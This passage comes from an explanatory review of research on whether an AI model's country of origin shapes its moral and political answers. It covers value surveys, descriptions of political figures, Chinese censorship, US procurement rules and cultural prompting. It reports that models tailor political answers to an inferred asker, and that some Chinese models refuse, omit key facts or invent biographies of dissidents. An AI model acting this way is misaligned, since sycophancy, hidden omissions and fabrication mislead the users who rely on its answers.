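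But all of these effects are small. The three WVS effects add up to 0.088, less than a third of the 0.30 gap. By this rough arithmetic, a Chinese model that answers in Chinese and is prompted with a Chinese identity is still about 0.2 closer to Americans than to Chinese respondents. On the MFQ-2, an identity worked best in a model from the same country, but on the WVS, identities worked slightly better on average in models from the other country. A Chinese identity therefore moved American models towards Chinese respondents a little more than it moved Chinese models on the WVS. Neither choosing a model nor prompting one gave the average Chinese respondent a close match.

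### The questions behind the gap

To find out which questions caused the gap, Haslett and colleagues removed questions and recalculated the similarities without them. Removing the six items on care shrank the MFQ-2 gap by 0.056, about a third. The models and the American participants both gave care their highest ratings, while the Chinese participants gave it average ones. Chinese and American models didn't differ detectably in this respect.

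Removing either loyalty or authority widened the gap between the models and Chinese participants, so on these foundations the models were, if anything, relatively close to Chinese opinion.

In the World Values Survey (WVS), Chinese respondents found homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans did, and found corporal punishment and claiming government benefits without being entitled to them more justifiable. The models were closer to the Americans on all four questions. Removing the question on homosexuality reduced the gap by 0.028, about a tenth of its size, which was the largest effect of any single question. Removing the question on corporal punishment reduced it by 0.025, the one on casual sex by 0.019, and the one on benefits by 0.018. The questions on abortion and divorce each had an effect of less than 0.01.

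Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did. On this question, which contributed most to the gap between the models and Chinese respondents, a Chinese user looking for her country's typical view would have done slightly better with an American model.

### Why Chinese models might have American priorities

Developers reveal so little about how they train their models that Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the causes. Their experiment doesn't test any of the explanations they suggest, although some fit the results better than others.

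One possible explanation for Western bias in language models is that so much of the available training text is in English. But *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. Naous and colleagues (2024) found Western biases even in models trained only on Arabic data.

Distillation is another possible explanation. Besides OpenAI's allegation against DeepSeek, Haslett and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that a DeepSeek model called itself GPT-4. Distillation could explain why a Chinese model resembles an American one, but not why the American model resembles Americans.

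The explanation that best fits the MFQ-2 results is that developers everywhere train their models to be harmless. The care items are largely about not hurting others, so a model trained to avoid harm will rate them highly, as Americans do but Chinese participants do not. Such training would explain why the care ratings don't depend on the developer's country. *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, a 2025 review, also found that models generally have a harm-averse moral profile.

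Harmlessness explains the WVS results less well. It's hard to see why a model that avoids harm would be relaxed about casual sex, though it might well reject corporal punishment if the people who trained it counted smacking as harm. Chinese companies may also have chosen these values on purpose, but Haslett and colleagues think it more likely that the values came with standard data and methods.

### How far to trust the result

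The WVS result without an assigned identity is based on 15 models. The other five, including GPT-4o and Ernie 4.5, refused at least one question in all 20 runs, so the team couldn't compare all their answers. More models answered when assigned a nationality, but the team still had to exclude three. If models refuse the questions on which they would differ most, excluding those models understates the differences between models.

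On the MFQ-2, the average answers of the Chinese participants fitted individual Americans slightly better than individual Chinese people. This may be because Americans agree with one another more about these items, which would make any sensible set of answers look somewhat American. The team found that the tilt towards Americans was much larger for each of the 20 models than for the Chinese average. The models therefore still lean American, but the size of the MFQ-2 gap exaggerates how much. The WVS answers don't have this problem, because the Chinese average fits Chinese individuals better than Americans.

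The regressions also treat each person-model pair as an observation, which yields many thousands of observations from ten models per country and makes tiny effects look statistically reliable. The developer effects of 0.004 and 0.008 could easily have been different if the team had picked other models. The main result is more reliable because every model leaned the same way.

Finally, the models are old by now. The set includes GPT-4 from 2023, and the newest models in it date from mid-2025.

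### Studies that found national differences

An earlier and much smaller study suggested the opposite. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, gave 472 moral scenarios in Chinese to two American models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, and two Chinese ones, ChatGLM2 and Ernie. Each scenario offered two actions, each representing one or two moral principles, and the team inferred from a model's choices how it ranks the principles. Ernie ranked public safety and social order near the top, which the team regards as collectivist, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro favoured respect for individual wishes.

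But when the team gave the same scenarios to 30 Chinese university students, the students' choices were closest to those of GPT-3.5 and Gemini. A Chinese model, ChatGLM2, matched the students best only in the ranking of principles. That ranking excluded choices the models had marked as uncertain, which made up 43% of ChatGLM2's choices. The Chinese models may also just have been weaker. Ernie gave consistent verdicts 53% of the time when asked about the same immoral act in two different ways, compared with 84% for GPT-3.5. The study covered only two early models per country and 30 students, so it is mainly of historical interest.

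More recently, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* that models do reflect the countries that made them. They had two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5, agree or disagree with 281 statements from Kialo, an online debating site. They scored the answers on six dimensions that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power. For example, the American models tended to agree that unpaid internships should be banned, while the Chinese models tended to disagree, and the researchers counted disagreement as greater acceptance of unequal power. On all six dimensions, the Chinese and American models differed in the same direction as Chinese and American people.

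For this comparison, though, Negru and colleagues used only the statements on which the two pairs of models had disagreed, which exaggerates the difference between the pairs. Across all the statements, DeepSeek fit the American pattern on acceptance of unequal power and scored highest of the four models on indulgence, while Qwen stayed close to the Chinese pattern.

When all four models answered in English, their individual scores followed national lines even less closely. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-4.1 and Qwen both scored 0.18 for long-term orientation, while Llama and DeepSeek both scored 1.09. GPT-4.1 was closer to Qwen than to Llama on five of the six dimensions. A user looking for an alternative to GPT-4.1 would have found a bigger difference in Llama, another American model, than in Alibaba's Qwen.

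Both findings can be true. Chinese models could answer slightly more like Chinese people than American models do, as the WVS results also suggest, while both still answer much more like Americans.

Other tests mostly agree with Haslett and colleagues. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 closely matched American respondents, but not Chinese ones, on Hofstede's own questionnaire. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tested eight models, including two Chinese ones, and none strongly matched China. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's agreement with people's opinions varied by country in much the same way as GPT-4's.

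In *CCD-Bench* (2025), a model's developer was a better guide to its cultural preferences than its country was. The study recorded which cultures' answers 17 models preferred and grouped models with similar preferences. Models from the same developer usually ended up close together, whereas American models were spread across both main groups. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen landed in different groups, as did models from Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. A user who has tried one Claude model can therefore make a fair guess about another, but knowing that a model is Chinese would help her much less.

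The Chinese models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Whether the Chinese models of 2026 answer value surveys differently is still unknown.

### Models built for other countries

Some governments and companies now build models specifically for their own country, often called "sovereign AI". Chae and colleagues tested several of these on 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions per country, taken from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. GPT-4o answered 88% of the Korean questions correctly, compared with 72% for HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver. GPT-4o scored 27 percentage points higher than Typhoon, a Thai model, on the Thai questions, and beat Mistral's model 98% to 95% on the French ones. China was the only country where a home-built model came first, with Qwen2 scoring 85% and GPT-4o 82%.

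Size explains part of this, since Typhoon and the Nordic model in the test are small. The questions also measure knowledge rather than values. Whether a model correctly answers a question about holidays under the Joseon dynasty doesn't show whether it reflects Korean views on filial duty. But the results undermine the assumption that a model built at home will understand its users best.

A model's nationality isn't always clear either. Saudi and Chinese institutions developed AceGPT for Arabic speakers. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which compares regional models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, therefore classifies models by the region or language they serve rather than by their developer's location. It also repeats each survey question under ten differently worded system prompts, a sensible precaution given how much wording can change a model's answers.

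### Whether a survey answer is a stable value

A person who rates divorce 8 on the WVS probably holds a view about divorce and would give a similar rating next week or to another interviewer, but researchers can't assume this of a model. According to the 2025 review of psychometric tests, a model's score on a moral questionnaire doesn't necessarily reflect stable moral beliefs.

The language and wording of the questions can change such scores. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found this with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic left–right axis and a social libertarian–authoritarian axis. The test measures ideology rather than national values, but the five models they tested included France's Mistral Large and China's Qwen 2.5. On economics, Mistral Large was the furthest right of the five in English, where Qwen 2.5 was the furthest left,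 but Mistral Large was the furthest left in Spanish.

Poor translation could have caused these shifts between languages, so the team repeated the test with a new machine translation of the English questionnaire. Of the 13 shifts that hadn't depended on a handful of questions, 12 remained. Rewording the statements within each language affected the results more. For example, GPT-3.5's shift of 2.1 points to the right on economics between English and Spanish disappeared. A different political questionnaire also produced differences between languages, but often for other models or in another direction.

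The models' broad position was much more stable. All five stayed on the economic left in all three languages, and only GPT-3.5 in French crossed the middle of the social axis. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite Weeber and colleagues (2026), who found very few differences between five Western European languages. It therefore seems reasonable to trust a finding that all models lean the same way, but to distrust rankings of models with similar scores. Haslett and colleagues' main result is that all models lean the same way, but their estimates of how much the developer's country matters are small enough that another wording or survey might change them.

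A model's answers can also depend on who appears to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested this on five American models and DeepSeek-R1, using American party politics, again not national values. On the 500 Pew questions that divide the two American parties most, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats in 70–77% of cases. When the researchers added a sentence before each question in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%. Measured by the distance between the models' answers and the public's, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left.

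Törnberg and Schimmel think that the models assume a left-leaning asker when the prompt doesn't say who is asking. In a follow-up with 30 questions, they had the models guess which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the asker wasn't introduced, the models picked the Democrats' answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one. When the researchers had models describe the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, a pollster or an academic.

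A model may instead treat "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to write like one, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift. The models also had little room to move further left. When the asker claimed to be a student with civics homework, a retiree or an ordinary American, the answers hardly changed. If the models leaned left mainly because they were tailoring their answers to an imagined academic, a retiree should have received noticeably more conservative answers. The lean therefore seems to be a real default, though a single sentence can reverse it.

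DeepSeek-R1 also behaved like the American models on the Political Compass. Its default score matched that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its score was among those that shifted most when the asker was conservative. An American conservative would have gotten answers closer to her own views by mentioning her politics than by switching to the Chinese model.

It is less clear whether a user's nationality has a similar effect. Haslett and colleagues told the models that the models themselves were Chinese, not that the user was. A survey in Chinese presumably suggests a Chinese user, but it changed the answers only a little. Models may have learned much more about what American partisans want to hear than about what people in Shanghai want to hear, or language may be a weaker hint than a stated identity. An experiment that gives models the WVS or the MFQ-2 and has the user say where they are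 from could separate these explanations.

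## Tests of open answers and refusals

People are more likely to ask a chatbot who someone was or what happened at an event than to ask it to rate divorce from 1 to 10. A model's answer to a question about a person or event can favour one side without stating an opinion. Tests with such questions have shown clearer national differences than the moral surveys did, in which Chinese models answered much like American people.

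### Descriptions of political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 politically important people. The models came from the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The people were all born after 1850 and have Wikipedia summaries in all six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). Each model answered in whichever of these languages it supports.

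The test begins with a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". Then, in a new conversation, the same model reads its own description, which the prompt attributes to "someone", and rates what the writer probably thinks of Snowden, from very negative to very positive. Claude rated its own description of Snowden as neutral. Nothing in the first request suggests that anyone is studying the model's opinions. This is an advantage over surveys, since Törnberg and Schimmel found that models change their survey answers to suit whoever seems to be asking. The test's weakness is that each model rates its own description, and human readers might have rated it differently.

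To turn ratings of people into scores for ideologies, the team gave each person tags from a set of 61, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it. The team converted the ratings to numbers from 0 to 1 and averaged them over everyone with the same tag. If a model describes three advocates of nationalisation neutrally (0.5) and a fourth very positively (1), it scores 0.625 for that tag. Each combination of a model and a language therefore has 61 scores.

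A single axis accounts for 54.7% of the variation in these scores, and the team interprets it as running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Answers in English, French and Spanish fell towards the progressive end, while those in Arabic, Chinese and Russian fell towards the conservative end. The models' answers were relatively favourable to critics of the West in Russian and to people who favour China in Chinese.

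The developer's region made a similar difference. Western models gave relatively high marks to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) found that Chinese models were more critical of people whom China regards as dissidents. The two models built for Arabic speakers, Jais and Silma, were at the conservative end of the axis and differed most from the rest. The pattern was less clear for Russian models, which gave relatively high marks to both friends and opponents of the United States.

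The contrast was sharpest when the team compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with a few exceptions. But this comparison changes both the language and the developer, so it can't show how much a user would gain by changing only the developer. The regional averages have a milder form of this problem, because they pool each model's answers in all the languages it supports, and models from different regions support different languages.

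The team also compared models only with one another, not with the people of any country, so the results show that Chinese and American models praise different politicians, but not that a typical Chinese person would agree with the Chinese models. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the effects may be relatively small in isolation but could matter because so many people will use these models.

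### Differences within one country

Models from the same country also disagreed. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was much more favourable than xAI's Grok to people associated with inclusion, equity and sustainability, while Grok preferred advocates of national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini.

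Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was relatively favourable to people who had worked for disadvantaged groups or the environment, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan preferred central planners. Qwen also leaned more towards the United States and Europe, and Wenxiaoyan more towards China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the Chinese market, while Alibaba wants Qwen to compete with Western models abroad. If so, the intended customers help explain a difference that nationality cannot, since both developers are Chinese. Economists have found that customers also influence the political slant of American newspapers.

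Buyl and colleagues see this variety as healthy. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who wants democracies to let opposing views compete and thinks neutrality is an illusion. They recommend that people who choose a model for cultural, political or journalistic work consider its ideology along with its price and accuracy, and that regulators prevent monopolies and make developers disclose their design choices. De Bie compares this to a free press. The argument supports choice among models, but hardly choice by country, since someone who wanted an alternative to Gemini's politics could have found one in Grok, another American model.

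### Questions that Chinese models refuse

A model can also decline to describe a dissident at all. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They took the questions from three sources:

- events that the Chinese government had censored on social media;
- events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022;
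- pages of the Chinese-language Wikipedia that China had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015.

Each model generally answered every question in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused far more often.

| Model | Developer's country | Share of questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | China | 36% |
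| Ernie Bot (2023) | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | China | 10% |
| Llama 2, uncensored version (2023) | United States | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) and GPT-4o (2025) | United States | 0% |

The Chinese models' answers were also generally shorter, and on average they were still shorter after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals. BaiChuan's responses averaged only 172 characters.

The results on accuracy are less clear. Pan and Xu call an answer completely inaccurate if it leaves out the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the OpenAI models. The rate was about 8% for both BaiChuan and ChatGLM, but BaiChuan answered only 40% of the questions. If its 8% is a share of all questions, including those it refused, about a fifth of its answers were completely inaccurate.

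Some inaccurate answers disputed the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. Others left out the main point. An answer about internet censorship praised lawful management of the internet but omitted the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Others contained fabrications. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, a Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned for calling for political reform, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

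### China's rules and their effect

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids content that incites people to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Article 17 requires a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file its algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before it opens to the public. The regulator counted 238 completed filings in 2024.

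More detailed standards tell companies how to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated one that names more than 30 safety risks. Many of these, such as copyright infringement, also worry regulators elsewhere, but the standard includes guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history. In *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET introduces the final national standard and doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

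These rules could explain the refusals, but so could the training text. China has censored its internet for decades, so Chinese websites contain little about protests or dissidents for a model to learn from. Chinese developers may also have weaker technology, or customers who want different things. Pan and Xu made three comparisons to separate these explanations.

The researchers first asked the questions in English as well as Chinese. If censored Chinese training text were the main cause of the refusals, models should refuse mostly in Chinese. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This weakens the training-text explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model that has read little about a dissident in any language won't know more about him when asked in English.

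Pan and Xu then looked separately at 30 of the questions, on subjects that the government lets people discuss, and found that Chinese and American models differed much less. Weak technology is therefore an unlikely explanation, because a weak model should do badly on these questions too. But the result is poor evidence against training text as the explanation. Pan and Xu had confirmed that the subjects were permitted by checking that Baidu's censored search engine returned information about them, so the Chinese internet covers them, and a model trained on it would be expected to answer.

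ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four Chinese models whose tested version predates the 2023 rules. This fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, but this is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain its openness.

The refusals suggest deliberate training or filtering, because a model that lacks information often invents an answer. However, Pan and Xu found refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", "sorry" and "I do not know", so in some cases the model may just have lacked the information.

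The researchers accept that their study doesn't prove that the rules caused the difference. State censorship and training text aren't fully separate causes, because the 2023 rules make companies responsible for the lawfulness of their training data. In 2025 the regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources during an enforcement campaign. Chinese regulation probably accounts for much of the gap, but the study doesn't show how much of that effect comes from filtering training text and how much from training models to refuse.

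### What the United States asks of the models it buys

The American government also has rules about models' values, but they apply to its own purchases. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be nonpartisan and not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

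As an exception to the neutrality principle, developers may build in partisan judgments if the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the openness requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The order also states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". An American company can therefore still sell the public a model with any politics, although one that also sells to the government may prefer to maintain a single version.

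*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in December, tells agencies how to apply the order. ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal business, reports that agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, model documentation, user resources and a way for users to give feedback. They may also ask about training and evaluation, but should avoid demanding the model's weights. The Department of Energy (2026) has since made similar rules mandatory for its own contracts. OMB's instructions lapse in December 2027 unless it extends them, according to Digital Policy Alert.

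Hickok (2026) objects that the instructions let vendors evaluate their own models and require little scrutiny of existing contracts. The order counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of DEI, so a model could breach the order by treating either as an established fact, as many Americans do. Buyl and colleagues warn that governments can abuse neutrality rules because nobody can define neutrality without taking a side. However, the exception for disclosed judgments comes close to the transparency they recommend instead.

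China requires services for the public to promote certain values and exclude certain content. The United States, as a customer, asks developers for models without hidden partisan values, but its order names only one ideology as an example of what to avoid.

### Different values and missing information

A model's answers could reflect Chinese official values without withholding information. An answer might explain that Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize, that he called for an end to one-party rule and that China imprisoned him, then add that the government was right to do so because he threatened stability. Users who reject that judgment could still learn the facts. An answer that calls Liu a Japanese scientist is useless to anyone who wants to know who he was, whatever their politics.

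Value pluralists have a reason to want the first kind of model to exist, because people reasonably disagree about how to weigh stability against freedom. That disagreement gives them no reason to want a model that writes a false biography. Refusing to discuss dissidents may in a sense fit the values of people who approve of censorship, but those people can still want the model to be correct when it does answer.

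The two studies mostly measure different sides of this distinction. Buyl and colleagues checked the models' descriptions against Wikipedia summaries and filtered out poor matches, so their scores mainly reflect how a model rates people it has described correctly. Pan and Xu measured what models leave out or get wrong. The two sides overlap, because a description that omits an activist's imprisonment can be accurate in every sentence and still make her look less admirable.

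Competition helps users get missing information more than it helps them find a model that shares their values. In the games of competing developers, a rival can win over a poorly informed user by telling her what she needs to know. Similarly, someone who gets a refusal from DeepSeek can ask GPT-4o the same question, and GPT-4o almost always replies on these subjects. She needs a model whose developer has no reason to hide the answer, even if the model doesn't share her country's outlook. People in China have the most to gain from this, but China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023.

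She also has to notice when something is missing. A refusal is obvious, but an answer that omits the Great Firewall looks complete to a reader who has never heard of it. Pan and Xu point out that well-informed users often ask sensitive questions to test a model and learn little, while people looking for basic facts lose the most. Censorship can also affect unexpected topics. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions on nearby rocks praise Mao Zedong.

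People outside China can encounter these gaps without choosing a Chinese model if a company in their own country has built its product on one. Pan and Xu give the example of GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists based on Qwen, which raised concerns about censorship. They sent their test questions to the models through a programming interface, and consumer apps can be stricter. Ernie Bot responded to some questions by suggesting a change of subject, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the user's history.

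### A Swedish voter's choice

Most people live outside China and the United States, and most of their political questions are about their own country. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models in Swedish shortly before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026. They took 97 proposals from popular websites that match voters with parties, added ten of their own, and combined each of the 107 with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or an opinion piece. They wrote a neutral prompt for each combination, one in favour of the proposal and one against it, for a total of 24,717 prompts per model.

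Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each text on a scale from "only pro" to "only con". The team used the labels for responses to the neutral prompts to give each model a position on each proposal, from −2 (fully against) to +2 (fully in favour). They then correlated each model's 107 positions with those of the other five models.

| Model | Developer's country | Average correlation with the other models | Proposals on which most texts were balanced |
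|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | 0.82 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 0.82 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 0.81 | 11 |
| Mistral Large | France | 0.79 | 22 |
| GPT Chat Latest | United States | 0.77 | 77 |
| Grok 4.3 | United States | 0.63 | 9 |

Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles even though they come from three countries. The two models that stood out, GPT and Grok, are both American. GPT usually wrote balanced text, while Grok took more conservative positions on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.22 and the other five averaged −0.03. A Swede who wanted a conservative model would have found Grok the most distinctive, but couldn't have guessed this from its country of origin.

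The study probably overstates how far the models agree. The paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which is already a request for one side. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. Apart from Grok, the models on average supported both introducing a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act, two proposals that point in opposite political directions. Part of the similarity may therefore come from the models following the same requests. People have also not yet checked a sample of the automatic classifications.

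Comparing the models with the parties reveals even less. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, at an average distance of 1.45 to 1.52 points, but no difference between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The parties' positions are all −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that scored zero on everything would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. The six models were no closer to the Social Democrats than such a model could be. A voter choosing among them wouldn't find one that reliably agrees with her party.

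She would do better to tell any of the models what she wants. The models complied with 97–99% of Bruinsma and colleagues' requests for text against a proposal and 83–93% of their requests for text in favour. DeepSeek refused most often, but only for 2.9% of all prompts. Swedish domestic politics rarely touches the subjects that Chinese censors care about. DeepSeek also returned blank text for 7% of the prompts, nearly always because it had reached the length limit.

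### Voting advice in Japan

In Japan, switching developers would have made little difference to left-leaning voters who asked for advice. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, sent 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI during the 2026 lower house election. Two were versions of the same Grok model, and one of these could search the social network X as well as the web. Each profile gave the voter's sex and region, and most added a position on one of 12 issues.

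When the voter stated no political position, the models showed no common lean to the left. Two of the five refused to recommend a party more than half the time, and the other three recommended the governing conservative Liberal Democratic Party in 41–50% of cases. When the voter stated just one opinion, opposition to amending the constitution, the chance that a model recommended the Japanese Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Two smaller parties, Reiwa and the Social Democratic Party, held equally left-wing positions on this and several other issues, but the models didn't favour them in the same way. Four of the strongest models available in March 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, showed the same pattern in a follow-up test.

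Miyazaki and Hall attribute the convergence to which sources the models could access. The Communist Party keeps its website and newspaper open to everyone, while major Japanese news organisations block the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Models often mistook the party's newspaper for independent journalism. Party websites were the main kind of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's responses.

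This can't be the whole explanation. Grok cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, and when it searched only the web, it cited the business newspaper Nikkei about twice as often as the Communist Party's site. Yet the two Grok versions had the strongest tendency to recommend the party to opponents of constitutional amendment. The models may also have learned during training to associate that position with the Communists.

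Every model in the study was American, so the study can't show whether a Chinese or Japanese model would have advised differently. It shows that rival companies' models can give the same questionable advice without any of the companies intending it. If the models depend on the same open websites, a voter who consults three of them may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

### Why the subject of the question matters

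Chinese and American models differed little when researchers asked about private morality, but a lot when they asked about dissidents and political leaders. In the Swedish results, where models also answered in free text, DeepSeek resembled Claude, Gemini and Mistral. This is evidence against the explanation that free text shows national differences that ratings miss, though the models were newer than those in the earlier tests.

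The subject of the questions is a better explanation. China's rules protect the state, the socialist system and national unity, and a model can call casual sex or divorce justifiable without threatening any of them. Chinese developers therefore have a strong reason to control what their models say about Liu Xiaobo, and much less reason to change moral attitudes that came from standard training data and methods. Haslett and colleagues left most political questions out of their survey, including those on the subjects where Chinese models differ most.

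A model's Chinese origin is therefore a useful warning for a user in Nairobi or Lyon who asks about Taiwan or the Chinese leadership, but she can infer little from it about the advice she will get on raising a child.

The models for Arabic speakers may be an exception. Jais and Silma rated people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights lower than other models did, and these topics are closer to the social attitudes that value surveys measure. But they are only two models, both small compared with the American ones, and Buyl and colleagues didn't compare the models' ratings with what people in Arab countries think.

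## Prompting experiments

Haslett and colleagues found that giving a model a national identity in one sentence affected its survey answers more than its developer's country did, but the effect was still small. They tested only two countries and one such instruction. Other researchers have tested cultural prompting on up to 107 countries and territories, some with newer models or more detailed instructions, and have sometimes found much larger effects.

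### From ten answers to a point on a map

Many of these experiments use a method that Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) developed in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*.

1. The researchers tell the model who it is, for example an average human being who was born in Jordan and lives there.
2. The model answers ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, the choice between security and self-expression, and whether children should learn obedience or independence.
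3. The researchers repeat this with ten wordings of the instruction, such as "typical person" instead of "average human being", and average the results.
4. They turn the ten answers into two coordinates on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Each answer gets one weight for each axis, and the weighted answers add up to the model's position. The weights come from a statistical analysis of how people's answers vary together.
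5. They measure the straight-line distance from the model's point to the point for the country's real population.

The distance between a model at (x, y) and a country at (a, b) is √((x − a)² + (y − b)²). To use invented numbers, a country at (−1, −2) and an unprompted model at (3, 1) are √(16 + 9) = 5 apart. If prompting moves the model to (−1, 0), the distance falls to 2, so 40% of the gap remains.

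Two coordinates can't preserve all the information in ten answers, so a model may match a country's position because the model's errors cancel out. The method also compares averages, so it doesn't measure how much people in the same country disagree.

### Early results

Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's answers were at a distance of 0.20 from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's. Naming the country reduced the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and each country's from 2.42 to 1.57, leaving about 65% of the gap. For GPT-3, the average fell less, from 2.39 to 2.11.

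Results varied widely around the average. Prompting helped for 71% of the countries and territories. The Jordanian prompt brought GPT-4o to within 0.36 of Jordan, a close match. The Finnish prompt increased its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43, so a Finnish user would have got more typically Finnish answers without it. Distances also grew for Switzerland (0.45 to 2.48) and Taiwan (2.40 to 3.94). Finland and Switzerland may have done badly because GPT-4o's default answers already suited them, so almost any change made the fit worse. This can't explain the result for Taiwan, which was already far from the default.

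Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, asked how much a persona can change a model's values. They gave seven models 200 invented personas per questionnaire, each with random traits such as age, sex, religion, occupation and country. On average, about 60% of a model's answers still fell on a single option of the six-point scale.

Some values changed much less than others. On an older version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, about 90% of the answers on harm and fairness fell on two of the six options, compared with 62–68% for loyalty, authority and purity. The personas' religion had a large effect on their tradition scores. In a subset of the models, the average ranged from 2.48 for personas without a religion to 4.32 for Orthodox ones.

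This could be a problem for Chinese users in particular, because Haslett and colleagues' models rated care much higher than Chinese participants did. If personas barely change a model's answers about harm, a Chinese persona will leave most of that difference in place. But Lee and colleagues measured how far answers moved, not whether they matched real people's. One of their items was that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. People of most backgrounds presumably agree, so a model's answer shouldn't change much with the persona.

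### Eight models and six countries

*The American Ghost in the Machine* used Hofstede's questionnaire to test prompting. The questionnaire has 24 questions, many of them about work. Eight models each took it 50 times with no assigned nationality and 50 times as an average person from each of six countries. The study calculated a score for each of Hofstede's six dimensions, then added up the six differences between the model's scores and the country's.

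Over all six countries, prompting reduced the total distance for seven of the eight models. Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3.1 improved most, by about a quarter, while GPT-4.1 improved by less than 4%. The total for Llama 3.1 grew by 38%. (The paper's own percentages divide by the distance after prompting, which makes the improvements look larger.)

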